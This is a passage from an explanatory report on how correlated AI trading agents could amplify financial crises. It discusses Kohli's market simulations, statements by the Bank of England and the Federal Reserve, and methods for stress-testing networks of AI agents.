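The choice of shock matters more. Kohli also simulated false information that made agents pessimistic for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% when this affected only the largest provider, with 80% of the agents, and by 0.19% when it affected one of ten equal providers. An operator worried about a flaw in one model therefore has reason to diversify, although diversification had no effect in the main experiment.

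The importance of automatic selling follows largely from the model's assumptions. Kohli took the risk rules from volatility-controlled funds and from portfolio insurance, a strategy that sold automatically in the crash of 1987. The simulated agents are simple programs, not language models, and Kohli notes that large-scale data on trading by language-model agents do not yet exist. In the *Ex Machina* experiment, investors running on the same language model with the same prompt sometimes made different choices, so real agents might sell less uniformly than these rules imply. They might also share reasons to sell that the rules leave out.

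The 63% reduction is less sensitive to the test's assumptions. Kohli repeated the test under 14 other assumptions, including faster price recovery and risk rules for every agent, and the reduction was always between 59% and 70%. The evidence that clients lose nothing is weaker. In the main experiment, the measures raised clients' risk-adjusted return by 0.36 percentage points a year, give or take 0.34. Under the other assumptions, the margins of error were 0.6 to 8.9 points, too wide to rule out a substantial cost to clients.

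Suppose each 1% fall in prices triggers sales that lower prices by another κ percent. κ then acts as the branching mean, so the fall has no limit once κ reaches 1. Under the square-root rule, each successive sale moves prices less, which normally stops the process. In a further variation, Kohli let other traders withdraw when markets became volatile, so that each sale moved prices more. One of three simulated economies collapsed when this could raise the effect of a sale up to threefold, but none did when the limit was twofold. All three economies with the combined measures stayed stable.

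This instability may be the most important result for a regulator, but it comes from only three runs. The averages also vary between experiments. The baseline value at risk is 1.41% in one and 1.95% in another with apparently the same settings.

The 2020 replay counts some selling twice, because the historical prices already reflect sales by real funds with volatility targets. It also keeps the rest of history fixed, although central banks and other investors might have responded to a deeper fall.

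Kohli proposes an index that regulators could calculate without knowing which agent uses which model. It combines the variability of the agents' total trading with market volatility and an estimate of how strongly trades move prices. Across 80 simulated economies not used to fit it, the index explained 56% of the variation in later value at risk, while provider concentration explained none. Kohli derived the index from the same price rule that all of these economies follow, so the index's accuracy in a real market is unknown.

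### What public bodies have tested and recommended

The Bank of England has described work of this kind, much of it still in development. In a letter published on April 16, 2026, it told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it was testing AI risks with scenario analysis and simulations, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability* quotes the letter's author, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden, who wrote that the Bank was working with other countries on methods to simulate how trading agents might worsen a crisis by acting alike. The Bank was also working to add AI scenarios to cyber and operational tests of financial firms.

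Other statements are requests, plans or recommendations. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) contains a request for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. In June, Breeden recommended that supervisors stress-test disruptions affecting several firms, according to Central Banking's *Agentic AI’s ‘step change’ poses systemic cyber risks*. Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) describes a planned exercise on job losses and loan defaults caused by AI. That exercise would test how banks withstand an economic shock, not how failures spread among AI systems.

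Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, discussed AI and financial stability in a speech on November 16, 2026 (*Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he warned that traders who use a few models trained on overlapping data might react alike, but said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading.

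Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reports that Barr also warned that a bank run could develop within minutes if many customers used similar agents. He called for strict authentication, explicit customer consent to each action and technical limits on what agents may do.

A reverse test could turn this warning into a quantity supervisors can measure. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in deposits and can pay out $20 billion within an hour. It runs out of cash if agents controlling more than 20% of deposits withdraw them on the same signal within that hour. If agents control 30% of deposits and all follow one rule, they can withdraw $30 billion, and the bank runs out of cash. If those deposits are split equally among agents following three different rules, and a signal triggers only one rule, $10 billion leaves and the bank can pay. Supervisors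 would therefore need to know how much money agents could withdraw on the same signal, not just how much agents control in total.

The share of people who are worried about AI is not an estimate of the missing probability. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that 87% of contacts in a survey for the Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability named AI as a salient risk. Their concerns included cyberattacks, complex AI-related financing and a fall in share prices if AI earnings slow.

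Outside finance, the Australian government has funded two reports by the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. In one of them, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) advise organisations that control all their agents to use staged tests that gradually increase the possible harm, together with simulations, operating data and red teaming. Their list of failure modes includes cascading errors and the shared weaknesses of agents built on similar models. The guidance covers how to identify and analyse failures but leaves each organisation to assess their severity, so it does not provide a complete estimate of expected loss.

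*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems run by one organisation, systems that several organisations share under common rules, and open environments without a central authority. It makes no policy recommendations, but it identifies who can act on each risk and lists the evaluation of multi-agent systems as a gap in current methods. The type of system also affects who can run fault-injection tests. A company can cut off all its own agents from a model provider, but it needs other companies' cooperation to test theirs, and nobody can arrange a test of the whole network on the open internet.

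### Scenarios that nobody has seen before

Critics often object that stress tests use scenarios that resemble past failures. The objection applies to Kohli's replays, because all seven crises happened before AI agents managed money at scale. Similarly, someone designing a test after the outage at OpenAI's package repository would have thought to test for another outage, but not for the repository's use as a message board.

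A reverse test helps because it starts from the damage and does not require a known cause. If the unacceptable outcome is that a thousand supposedly isolated agents act together, testers have a reason to list every place where one agent can leave data that another can read. The package repository is one such place, but testers still have to imagine the outcome and recognise that the repository belongs on the list.

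Changing the network at random relies less on the tester's imagination. Removing random links shows which of the listed links the result depends on. It can also reveal new dangers if a removed link normally carries a correction or leads to a backup. But removal cannot reveal a link that is missing from the list, so the tester also has to add links at random.

A network of a hundred agents has 9,900 possible one-way message links. If each of 1,000 simulations adds ten of them at random, there is a 64% chance that at least one simulation includes a particular dangerous link. If the danger requires two particular links together, the chance that at least one simulation includes both is about 0.09%. Adding links at random is therefore a reasonable way to look for a single missing link but a poor way to find a combination.

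Stress tests work better for hidden shared components. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 of a hundred agents, but if the agents are similar, the tester does not need to find the particular 50 that share a component. Making any random group of 50 fail together shows roughly how much damage losing half the network would do, including the failures that follow. If a few agents are hubs, the tester should also try groups that contain them. Such a test can show that losing 50 agents would be ruinous without identifying anything that might make them fail, and the tester needs other evidence to estimate how often such a failure would happen.
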